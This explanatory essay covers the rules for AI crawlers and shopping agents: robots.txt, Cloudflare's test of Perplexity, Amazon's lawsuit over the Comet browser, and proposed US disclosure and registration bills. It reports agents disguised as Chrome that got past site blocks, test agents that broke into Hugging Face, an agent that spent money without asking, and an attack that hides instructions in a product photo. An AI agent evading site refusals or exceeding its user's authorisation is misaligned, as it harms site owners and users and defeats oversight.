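Websites usually ask through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised the format in 1994, and the IETF published it as a standard in 2022. The hotel in Lisbon might use this one:

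```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /booking/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /staff/
Crawl-delay: 10
```

Here the hotel asks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay off the whole site. It lets ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, read about the rooms but not open the booking pages. All other bots should keep out of the staff pages and wait ten seconds between requests. (The delay is a common addition that isn't in the IETF's standard, and some crawlers ignore it.)

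The format is easy to get wrong. A bot follows the group that names it, and uses the asterisk group only if no other group fits. The hotel forgot to repeat its rule about the staff pages in ChatGPT-User's group, so that bot could visit them. The file also reveals the location of the staff pages to anyone who opens it.

A robots.txt file doesn't block requests. If ChatGPT-User requests a booking page that the file disallows, the hotel's server will still send it unless the hotel has separately set the server to refuse. The standard states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization".

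A site also has to know which bots to name in its robots.txt file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) combined four sources into a list of 63 AI-related user agents, and Google-Agent has appeared since. The site could use an asterisk to ban every bot, but it would then disappear from search engines that obey the file.

Large sites often treat some bots differently from others. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked the robots.txt files of the 50 largest source domains in a dataset for training AI on images and text, covering 11.6 million items. Half of the items came from sites whose files named GPTBot, and for 93 percent of those items, the site banned it completely. Only 0.6 percent of all the items came from sites that banned every bot, and no site that named Google's image crawler banned it completely. These sites seem to have wanted visitors from search engines without supplying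 training data.

### Why the file suits crawlers better than errands

A crawler returns for thousands of pages, so it can read robots.txt first, keep a copy for a day and plan its route around the banned pages, whereas an agent may need only one page, once. Robots.txt is also limited in what it can express. A hotel can use it to close the booking pages, but not to specify that an agent may book for a registered guest or make at most two bookings a day.

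People's browsers have never checked robots.txt. OpenAI and Google compare software sent by a user to a browser when they explain why such software may ignore the file.

The likeness has limits. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search agents fetch pages on demand, reports that the agents reuse processed pages across accounts. If a page fetched for the woman in Chicago also helps to answer somebody in Denver, the company is storing pages for reuse, much as a crawler does. The user receives an answer instead of the page, so neither the user nor the publisher can see what the AI changed. The researchers looked for personalised links leaking between accounts through this reuse and found none.

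Newer standards mostly concern what happens to a page after somebody has fetched it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences. Under its 2025 drafts, a site could add a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt to ask that nobody train AI models on its content. The group had planned to finish by August 2025 but was still revising its vocabulary at the end of the year. Its task doesn't include technical enforcement. The line would be useful to a newspaper but not to a hotel that objects to booking agents, because booking a room doesn't involve training a model.

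Other proposals come closer to covering agents that run errands. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops are for AI customers, lists permission manifests, access terms that software can read and answer with a signed receipt, and separate interfaces for agents. These could include a rule like "two bookings a day", but they would still depend on the agent following it.

### How many bots comply

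*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots behaved under increasingly strict rules, from a delay between requests to a complete ban. A bot that obeys a complete ban fetches only robots.txt, so the researchers measured compliance with the ban as the share of a bot's visits that went to that file. A perfect score is 1, and a bot that read the file once and then fetched nine pages would score 0.1.

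Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied a good deal. The AI bots' high compliance surprised the researchers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* summarizes the same study less favorably, reporting that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. Both descriptions could be right, because a bot that visits once an hour obeys a ten-second delay even if it has never read the rule. High compliance with the mild rules may therefore be coincidental.

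Such studies mostly miss undeclared agents. Robots.txt is least suited to crawling done in response to a user's action. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which this kind of crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

### Cloudflare's trap for Perplexity

In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still reaching pages they had closed to its bots. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had listed, banned all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity what was on the sites. The answers included details from their pages.

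Cloudflare reported on 4 August 2025 that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, visits followed from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared traffic made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, its bot read the site's robots.txt file and stopped.

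Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches a page when a user asks a question and does not keep the page for training, so a site should treat the visit as the user's own, not a crawler's. It also disputed the numbers, accusing Cloudflare of wrongly attributing to it traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

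The trap is good evidence that undeclared software fetched banned pages for Perplexity's answers, since hardly anyone else knew that the domains existed. The count of millions is weaker evidence, because Cloudflare had to attribute ordinary-looking traffic on many sites to one company. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells tools to block such traffic. Perplexity's point about users has some force, but it doesn't explain the disguise, because an agent acting for a user can still identify itself.

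### Amazon sues

Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, on 9 July 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Amazon had already told Perplexity not to let its AI products use Amazon's store. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported.

The case turned on how Comet shops. Suppose that a user asks Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, to buy a 12-pack of batteries:

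1. Comet, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The user is already logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. A model on those servers works out the next move, such as a click on the search box, and sends back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then sends the next request to Amazon.

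Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the clearest account of this came from the EFF, a digital rights group, in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla was among those that joined the brief.

Perplexity's Comet browser sends the same user-agent string as Chrome, and Amazon accused it of posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that the browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string too, because many sites serve unfamiliar browsers badly. That is a good reason for a new browser to use Chrome's string but a weaker reason to hide that a program is doing the shopping, since Perplexity could have kept Chrome's name and added a word for the agent. Ropes & Gray note that this would have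 let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant.

### The injunction of 9 March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do
- obtained information from a protected computer
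- caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. Her reason, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity, and that authorization from Amazon's customers made no difference.

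The judge followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures combined people's social media accounts in one place. Its users had let it into their Facebook accounts, but Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. If that rule applied to every agent, a website could make an agent's further visits a breach of federal hacking law by sending its operator a letter telling it to stop.

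A judge ordered Perplexity to stop using agents in Amazon's password-protected areas and to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But the judge delayed the order for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it before it took effect, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. Comet could therefore keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

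### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June and set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which addresses only access, the first item on the list.

Smith began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool. That alone could not have cleared Perplexity, because the definition of a person the court cited includes companies. The court still had to decide whether Perplexity had gained access through the Assistant.

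The court relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or part of one. The user's browser had entered Amazon's system. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, and the court held that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry. It decided the case on the basis that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

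Neither side had a precedent that fitted well. The court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. In a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension had passively collected data already on the user's computer, whereas the Assistant clicks and makes purchases. The judges considered Comet more similar to the extension because, in both cases, the company's own servers did not access the website's servers.

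They also worried that if Perplexity had broken the CFAA, the shopper who asked for the batteries might be guilty of helping. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused.

The California claim failed for the same reason, but this part of the ruling looks less secure. The California statute also covers a person who causes unauthorized access, and Perplexity's servers determine the next click, which is close to what most people would call causing the access.

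Amazon's lawyer had made a similar point at the hearing, arguing that the shopping would stop if the connection to Perplexity were cut, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would then shop without connecting to Perplexity. Amazon would probably dislike that agent just as much. But the essay also raises a problem for Perplexity's side. A company could send its own commands through a customer's browser for purposes the customer doesn't know about. The traffic would come from the customer's computer, but most engineers would still hold the company responsible for the visit.

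### What the court left open

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges ruled only on the meaning of access under the CFAA and on the evidence before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also left open cases in which a company controls its agent so closely that the company itself enters the website.

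This matters for the agents most people now use, because Muse and Dots run on their operators' computers. When a Dot books the room in Lisbon, a machine that OpenAI controls contacts the hotel. The table applies the court's reasoning to different designs, but only the first and last rows rest on Ninth Circuit decisions.

| Design | Whose computer contacts the website | Probable position under the CFAA |
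|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's browser, such as Comet | The user's | The user accesses the site, and the company does not |
| Company sends its own commands through the user's browser | The user's | Open, because the company has much more control |
| Agent in the cloud, such as Muse or a Dot | The operator's | Open, but the operator looks much more like the one with access |
| Crawler that reads public pages | The operator's | The operator has access, but reading public pages is not "without authorization" |

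If a court found that a cloud agent had accessed a website, it would next have to decide whether the agent had permission, and *Power Ventures* is still good law on that question. In *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, Miller (2026) expects developers to respond to the ruling by building agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Websites find these agents the hardest to recognise, and the agents can't easily keep a signing key secret, so the ruling may encourage designs that are harder to trace.

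Wu thinks the test should be whom the agent was acting for, not where its computer is. An agent that does what its user asked would inherit the user's right to enter, wherever its server is. The company running the agent would lose that protection if it used the visit for a project of its own, and the website would have to prove that it had. This treats a Dot and Comet alike, which seems right, since the hotel receives the same booking from either. The weakness is that a website never sees the user's instruction, so it could often prove a company's real purpose only by suing and obtaining the company's records.

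Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The lawsuit went back to the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying more on contract than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depends on how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, so new evidence about that traffic could reopen the question of access.

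### What a website can still do

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet decided what Amazon could ask a court to forbid under two statutes, but did not order Amazon to serve anyone. A website may still block agents, as Amazon did with Muse almost seven weeks after the ruling. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

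A website can block only the agents it can recognise. Amazon at first blocked the Assistant, but Perplexity then allegedly disguised it. Amazon's engineers studied network traffic and browser data and built a "digital fingerprint" of Comet. A small hotel would have to leave such work to the company that filters its traffic. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that, for new domains, one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements. It also cites evidence that puzzles and similar challenges don't reliably keep agents out.

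A site with accounts can also enforce its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through such terms. Shoppers who send Muse to Amazon see a notice that its visits violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Those conditions bind the customers. To win a contract claim against Meta or Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company itself had accepted the terms. Otherwise, it would need a different claim, such as that the company induced customers to break them.

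A website can win under contract law even when its hacking claim fails. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public profiles was not access without authorization. hiQ then lost in the district court under LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because it had used fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended that December with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct. Amazon may hope to win under contract law too.

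Amazon could instead close the accounts of customers who use Comet. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so. A shop has an obvious reason not to punish people trying to buy from it. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, worries about those customers' legal position if the company behind the agent is not responsible. People could face claims on each site their agent visits, under terms they never read.

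Other claims depend on the harm. A site whose servers slow down under agents' requests might sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. A newspaper could sue over copying. Goldman describes a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats for a Hannah Montana tour. These claims are not much use against one agent that makes one booking, and a lawsuit would cost the hotel far more than the room.

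### Whose choice is it?

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon objects that Meta never announced Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta wrote at launch that these details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

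The comparison with restaurants is strongest when the shop has to deal with an agent's mistakes. If a hijacked agent orders an iPad for a thief, Amazon may have to handle the refund. Educated Guesswork accepts the danger but points out that ordinary browsers have security flaws too, and shops don't sue browser makers. It also describes an attack that Amazon is well placed to prevent, in which a seller hides instructions in a product photo on Amazon's own site.

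Amazon's other complaint, that agents spoil a shopping experience it has spent decades curating, is harder to accept, because people who use Comet on Amazon have chosen to do so. Some may prefer the agent because it can skip sponsored products. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon also runs an agent, Buy for Me, that buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers, and Wu cites a report that some brands never agreed to appear in it.

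The case for the user is that once a web page arrives on the reader's computer, the reader decides whether to enlarge the text, translate it, have a machine read it aloud, or hide the advertisements. Educated Guesswork argues that if Amazon's terms can forbid an agent and make its developer liable, another site's terms could do the same to ad blockers. Judge Smith had a similar concern, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, two civil liberties organisations, had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

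This argument is convincing for one shopper making one purchase, but it weakens as the visits add up. An ad blocker changes what happens on the reader's computer, whereas 5,000 agents checking an apartment site every hour add load to the site's servers. The site's owner pays for those visits, and no single user chose how many there would be in total.

The two sides are closer on disclosure than the lawsuit suggests. Users can have a right to choose a tool without the tool hiding what it is, and Amazon's main demand in its complaint was that agents identify themselves. But Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would block Comet if it did so, and an operator that discloses can lose customers to one that doesn't. A government permit wouldn't remove the incentive to hide, because Amazon could block a licensed agent as easily as an unlicensed one unless the law also required shops to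 admit it, as some bills would.

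## What would current laws, bills and registration proposals require?

The United States, the European Union, China and Singapore do not require a general permit to run an AI agent on the open internet, and the main American bills of 2026 would not create one. A New York bill and a similar one in Congress would penalise some agents that hide what they are. A Senate bill would require agent providers to register if they want guaranteed access to the largest platforms. China comes closest to requiring a permit, because its regulator reviews some AI services before the public can use them.

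### New York's bill on stealth crawlers

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), which the state legislature passed on 5 June 2026, defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website and lists AI agents among its examples. The definition would cover a Dot that opens one newspaper article for one user. Read literally, it would also cover an ordinary browser.

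The bill would require such software to identify itself and disclose its purpose to a news site at or before the time of access. Its user-agent string would have to accurately give its name, its version and the company behind it. The disclosure of purpose would have to include every possible use of the site's content, in a format the publisher can read.

Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), three lawyers writing in *Web Scraping Digest*, warn that a user-agent string may be technically unable to hold all this. The text requires only the identity to go in the string, so an operator could state the purpose in another line of the request, or on a card like the ones the IETF is drafting. Listing every possible use would be harder, because the operator can't know in advance what the user will want. An agent that reads an article may summarise it, translate it or quote it in an email. Operators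 would probably send every publisher the same long list, from which publishers would learn very little.

The word "accurate" could also be hard to apply. Chrome's user-agent string contains the names Mozilla and Safari, though neither is making the request. A court would presumably tolerate this long-standing practice, but would then have to decide how much of Chrome's string an agent may borrow. Google-Agent should be safe because it adds its own name to the part it borrows, but Comet probably would not be, because it sends the same string as Chrome.

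The string must name the company behind the software, which may not be the operator. If a hobbyist runs an open-source agent on a laptop, an accurate string would name the agent's developer, not the hobbyist. The bill therefore requires disclosure and a weak identifier, but nothing that would directly identify the person responsible.

Only news sources would get this protection. A site qualifies if it

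- serves a public-information function comparable to that of newspapers, broadcasters or magazines
- spends substantial labour, skill and money on producing content
- publishes or updates at least monthly and has a process for correcting errors
- has at least 1,000 monthly users in New York.

The hotel in Lisbon would not qualify, but a newspaper there with 1,000 regular readers in New York would, because the publisher doesn't have to be based in the state.

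An operator would break the law by deploying an undisclosed crawler in a way that "would damage, impair or burden" a news source's operation, or otherwise cause it economic harm. Leaving out the label would not be enough on its own. Another clause lets a court act without proof that anyone has been injured, so the state probably must show a harmful kind of conduct but need not measure a loss. Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not explain how the attorney general should identify such conduct. For example, if an undeclared agent summarises an article for its user, the newspaper might lose the few cents it would have earned from showing advertisements. That is a tiny economic harm, but the same agent might do this for millions of people.

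The state's attorney general could ask a court to stop the operator and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. The maximum penalty for 30 days would be $450,000 if an operator's whole campaign counted as one violation, or $45 million if the visits to each of 100 newspapers counted separately.

Publishers could not sue under the bill, but they would get a way to trace an undeclared agent. Before suing anyone, a publisher could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, which the clerk would have to issue. The subpoena would order an internet provider to hand over any information it has identifying the alleged violator. That might be the subscriber's name if the agent runs on a home computer, but only the name of a cloud company if it runs in a data centre. Martinez and colleagues found no apparent limit on what the publisher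 could then do with the name, so the publisher could use it to threaten or bring a different claim.

New York's proposed ban on bots that scrape news sites depends on Governor Kathy Hochul's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's prematurely headlined *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026). The New York State Broadcasters Association supports the bill. In August, the EFF and other civil society groups asked Hochul to reject it because of its effect on free expression (Alajaji and Noble, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*, 2026).

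The crawler bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on 13 October, and the outcome since then is unconfirmed. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reported on 23 November that Hochul had just finished with a batch of bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be wrong, but that is a different kind of disclosure, so the veto is weak evidence of her view of the crawler bill. For at least five bills in the batch, she had agreed with lawmakers on changes to pass next year. She could sign the crawler bill with a similar agreement, and the final rules might then differ from the text the legislature passed. Without such changes, the law would take effect 90 days after enactment.

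### The federal version

Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced a similar bill in Congress, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915), on 23 July 2026, with two co-sponsors. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Lee's office published a text of the bill dated six days before its introduction. That text uses nearly the same definition as New York's bill, with "bot" in place of "crawler", and it also names AI agents.

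| | New York's bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website, digital platform or online service |
| What the software must disclose | Product, version, company, and every use the content could be put to | Its identity and specific purpose, including any proposed use of the page |
| When hiding is unlawful | When it would burden a news source or cause it economic harm | When it is reasonably likely to burden a site, or when a bot deliberately poses as a human in connection with generative AI |
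| Highest penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation, rising with inflation |
| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general |
| Start | Ninetieth day after enactment | 180 days after enactment |

The federal bill contains two prohibitions. The first forbids anyone to "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" an undisclosed bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The second forbids anyone to intentionally misrepresent or conceal the nature of a bot that is for use with a generative AI model or service, so that the bot appears to be a human user. This second prohibition applies even if the site suffers no burden.

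The disguise rule would matter most for AI agents, because nearly all of them depend on a generative model. An operator could owe a penalty for disguising an agent even if the agent only booked one hotel room and burdened nobody. The FTC would have to prove intent, and Comet's developer could answer that it used Chrome's user-agent string so that pages would display properly. That answer would be less persuasive from an operator that also advertised its agent's ability to browse "like a human", as Browser Use's developer did.

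The burden rule would also avoid the question that decided Perplexity's appeal against Amazon's injunction, which was who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court held that the user had, not the company. Under the bill, it would be enough that a company had directed the bot. But a user also directs an agent, in the ordinary sense of the word, so the rule could cover users too. The woman in Chicago would be safe after one booking, which is unlikely to burden a hotel, but someone who told an undeclared agent to check a small shop's prices every second might not be.

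The burden rule does not require intent, so it might have applied to OpenAI's test agents when they broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI did not know the agents were on the internet. A possible penalty could have given the company one more reason to isolate its tests.

Neither rule limits how much load a declared bot can put on a site. Even if the crawlers straining Wikimedia's bandwidth declared their names and purposes, Wikimedia would still have to limit them itself.

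As in New York, much depends on how courts count violations. If 5,000 undeclared agents each checked an apartment site every hour, and every visit were a separate violation, one day's visits could in theory cost $6.36 billion, though no court is likely to order that. The bill gives the FTC no new power to issue regulations, so the agency could not use it to make a binding rule on how to count violations or what form of disclosure would always be enough. Operators would have to wait for court decisions.

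State attorneys general could seek damages on behalf of their residents, so a small business might get some compensation without suing. They would have to notify the FTC and could not sue a company under the bill while a federal case against it for the same violation was pending. The bill would preserve other remedies, including those in state law, so New York's rules could also apply.

Neither bill requires a signature. A scraper that falsely identified itself as ChatGPT would break the accuracy rule, but the website's operator would have to detect this. The bills would mainly affect companies that are easy to find and have money to lose.

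Both bills also let a site refuse an agent even if it makes a full and honest disclosure. Operators would therefore risk a fine if they didn't make that disclosure, and their agents would probably be blocked if they did. A Senate bill is meant to change that choice by offering access in return for registration.

### Registration in return for access

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. His office presents it as a way to open up the market for consumer agents (*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. Its full title is the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and it is before the Senate's commerce committee.

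According to the law firm DWT (2026), the introduced bill has four main parts. Large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to agents and provide an interface the agents can use. Agents would owe their users duties of loyalty and care, and the FTC would keep a register of companies that provide agents. The June draft has the same structure, so the registration scheme seems largely unchanged.

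The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the preceding year, including shops, social networks, financial services and AI services. A company can have obligations both as a platform and as an agent provider. Meta would have to open Facebook to other companies' agents and register as the provider of Muse. OpenAI might have to open ChatGPT to competing agents if it had enough American customers.

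Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse shows how the scheme would work:

1. Meta registers with the FTC before Muse uses Amazon's new interface. The FTC may let it register by self-attestation, which means that Meta itself states that it meets the terms.
2. A shopper authorises Muse to act on Amazon within certain limits, and can withdraw that permission later.
3. Muse sends its requests through the interface. Amazon must offer fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and Muse gets no more access than the shopper has.
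4. The FTC, or a certification body that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days of receiving it.
5. If Muse exceeds the limits that Amazon has published for the number or kind of requests, Amazon may charge Meta or restrict it. The charge must be in proportion to Amazon's costs and risks, and Meta can ask the FTC to review it.
6. If Muse fails Amazon's security or privacy standards, Amazon can shut it out at once. It must give Meta its reasons, report them to the FTC and allow Meta time to fix the problem. The draft puts this period at 14 days, in brackets that mark the number as provisional.
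7. Meta can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if Amazon's refusal was arbitrary or lacked support in the information that Amazon submitted.

Amazon could no longer exclude Muse simply because it preferred its customers to do their own shopping. It could still object on security grounds, but it would have to state its objections publicly and defend them before an agency.

The draft's traffic limits address the complaint about load, but only for large platforms. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The draft would not cover a small apartment site, which could still block agents but would get neither the new interface nor the FTC's help with a dispute.

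### Why it is not a general permit

California makes it unlawful to drive a car in autonomous mode on a public road without a permit. Warner's draft would require registration only for agents that use the interfaces large platforms would have to build. An unregistered agent could still book the Lisbon hotel, read newspapers and buy from thousands of smaller shops.

Accounts of the draft differ on whether large online platforms would have to turn away unregistered agents. Warner's office writes that only registered agents "shall be able to access large online platforms" to carry out delegated actions. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove a provider from the list but could not stop platforms from using providers that fall short of the standards. The draft's wording is closer to CyberScoop's account. It makes registration a condition for the provider and says that a platform "may" turn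 away an unregistered provider. The draft does not appear to forbid a platform such as Amazon from admitting an unregistered agent through some other arrangement.

DWT also points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and visit a site as the user, as Comet does. The bill was evidently written for agents that use a separate access channel with its own security checks. Perplexity could register and use that channel, or keep sending Comet through the ordinary customer site and rely on its victory in the Ninth Circuit. Amazon would presumably try to block agents from the customer site once the separate channel was open. If it succeeded, agents would in practice have to register to use the largest platforms, even without a general permit law.

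The draft is also less strict than a permit system about timing. A manufacturer in California must convince the Department of Motor Vehicles before its cars go on the road. The draft requires registration before access, but the evaluation may come up to 180 days after the application, and the text does not require the provider to wait for the result. An agent could therefore handle purchases for months before anyone examined its provider's statements, unless the FTC wrote a stricter rule.

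Warner's office wants registration to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the quiz app that Cambridge Analytica used to collect people's Facebook data. A provider could still lie about its purpose when self-attesting, but the FTC could later use the signed statement against it. The statement would be more useful if the provider is a real company with assets in the United States.

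The FTC could also remove a provider from the register if it or its agents broke their duties. Those duties mostly protect the user. An agent must

- keep the user's data secure, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale
- not benefit itself at the user's expense
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
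- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- not pass its powers to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission.

The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and nobody can waive the duties in a contract. These terms would cover the egg purchase in which an agent spent $31 without asking. They would give less protection to a stranger whose computer an agent attacked on its user's behalf, though the duty of care might cover that stranger, and a platform could exclude an agent that repeatedly took part in malicious activity. Warner's register mainly protects the person who chose the agent, unlike California's permit, which exists mainly to protect other people on the road.

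The rule on delegating powers would apply to the $400 flight to Lisbon if the airline's site were large enough. The woman in Chicago would have to approve her assistant's use of another company's booking agent, which would owe her the same duties as her assistant. The draft also gives the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify open protocols for delegation credentials, revocation and records, or to publish model standards where there are none. Platforms would have to publish their interface documentation within 120 days, so they might have to design the interfaces before they knew which standards NIST had chosen.

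### A hobbyist on the register

The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. A hobbyist running an open model on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use Amazon's interface. They would also owe the user duties of loyalty and care, and would have to keep records of the agent's actions for the user to request, even though they are the only user.

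Requiring private users to register is odd but not necessarily a mistake. Without that requirement, anyone could avoid the register by claiming to be a private user, and platforms would have to admit agents that aren't linked to a named person. Self-attestation could reduce the burden to a short online form. The scheme would also be much less demanding than California's, which requires $5 million in financial security.

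The number of registrations could be a bigger problem for the FTC than for hobbyists. Because providers would have to register, Meta would need one registration for its roughly ten million Muse accounts, while 100,000 hobbyists would each need their own. If all the hobbyists applied in the same half-year, the FTC and its certification bodies would have to evaluate about 550 applications a day. They would either check very little or need a simpler process for individuals.

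Certification would be optional. A provider with a certificate in good standing would be presumed to have met its duties, though the FTC could rebut this with evidence. Certification bodies would have to publish their standards and reassess providers periodically. The FTC could not recognise a body that was owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that got most of its revenue from one.

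That safeguard would still allow a certifier to earn 40 percent of its revenue from Meta and another 40 percent from OpenAI, even though it could hardly afford to fail either company. TRUSTe's record with privacy certificates suggests that the FTC would need to inspect the certifiers' work as well as their ownership.

### Goodman's critique

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports much of the draft's purpose. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she identifies rules that opened up telephone networks as the closest American precedents. In 1968, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the telephone monopoly had to let customers attach other companies' devices to its network. Goodman thinks independent agents could similarly help people find good deals and avoid manipulative website designs. An agent that secretly served the platform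 could do more harm than a targeted advertisement.

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet carry out the scheme. The law would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to cut an agent off, and better security than exists today. A model's written explanation is not a reliable record of why it acted. When several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them.

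The objection about records applies only partly to the draft, which requires records of actions but not of reasons. An operator can log every page an agent opened and every payment it made. That log would show that the agent bought the $372 seat, but not whether it chose the seat because it suited the user or because the airline had offered the agent's provider a commission.

Goodman's point about loyalty is therefore harder to answer. An agent has to infer what its user wants, because people seldom spell out how they weigh price against quality, convenience, status and ethics. If Alexa recommends one of Amazon's own products, it may be favouring Amazon or making a reasonable guess about the shopper. An assessor might find a strong bias by comparing thousands of recommendations across many users, but that could rarely settle one shopper's complaint.

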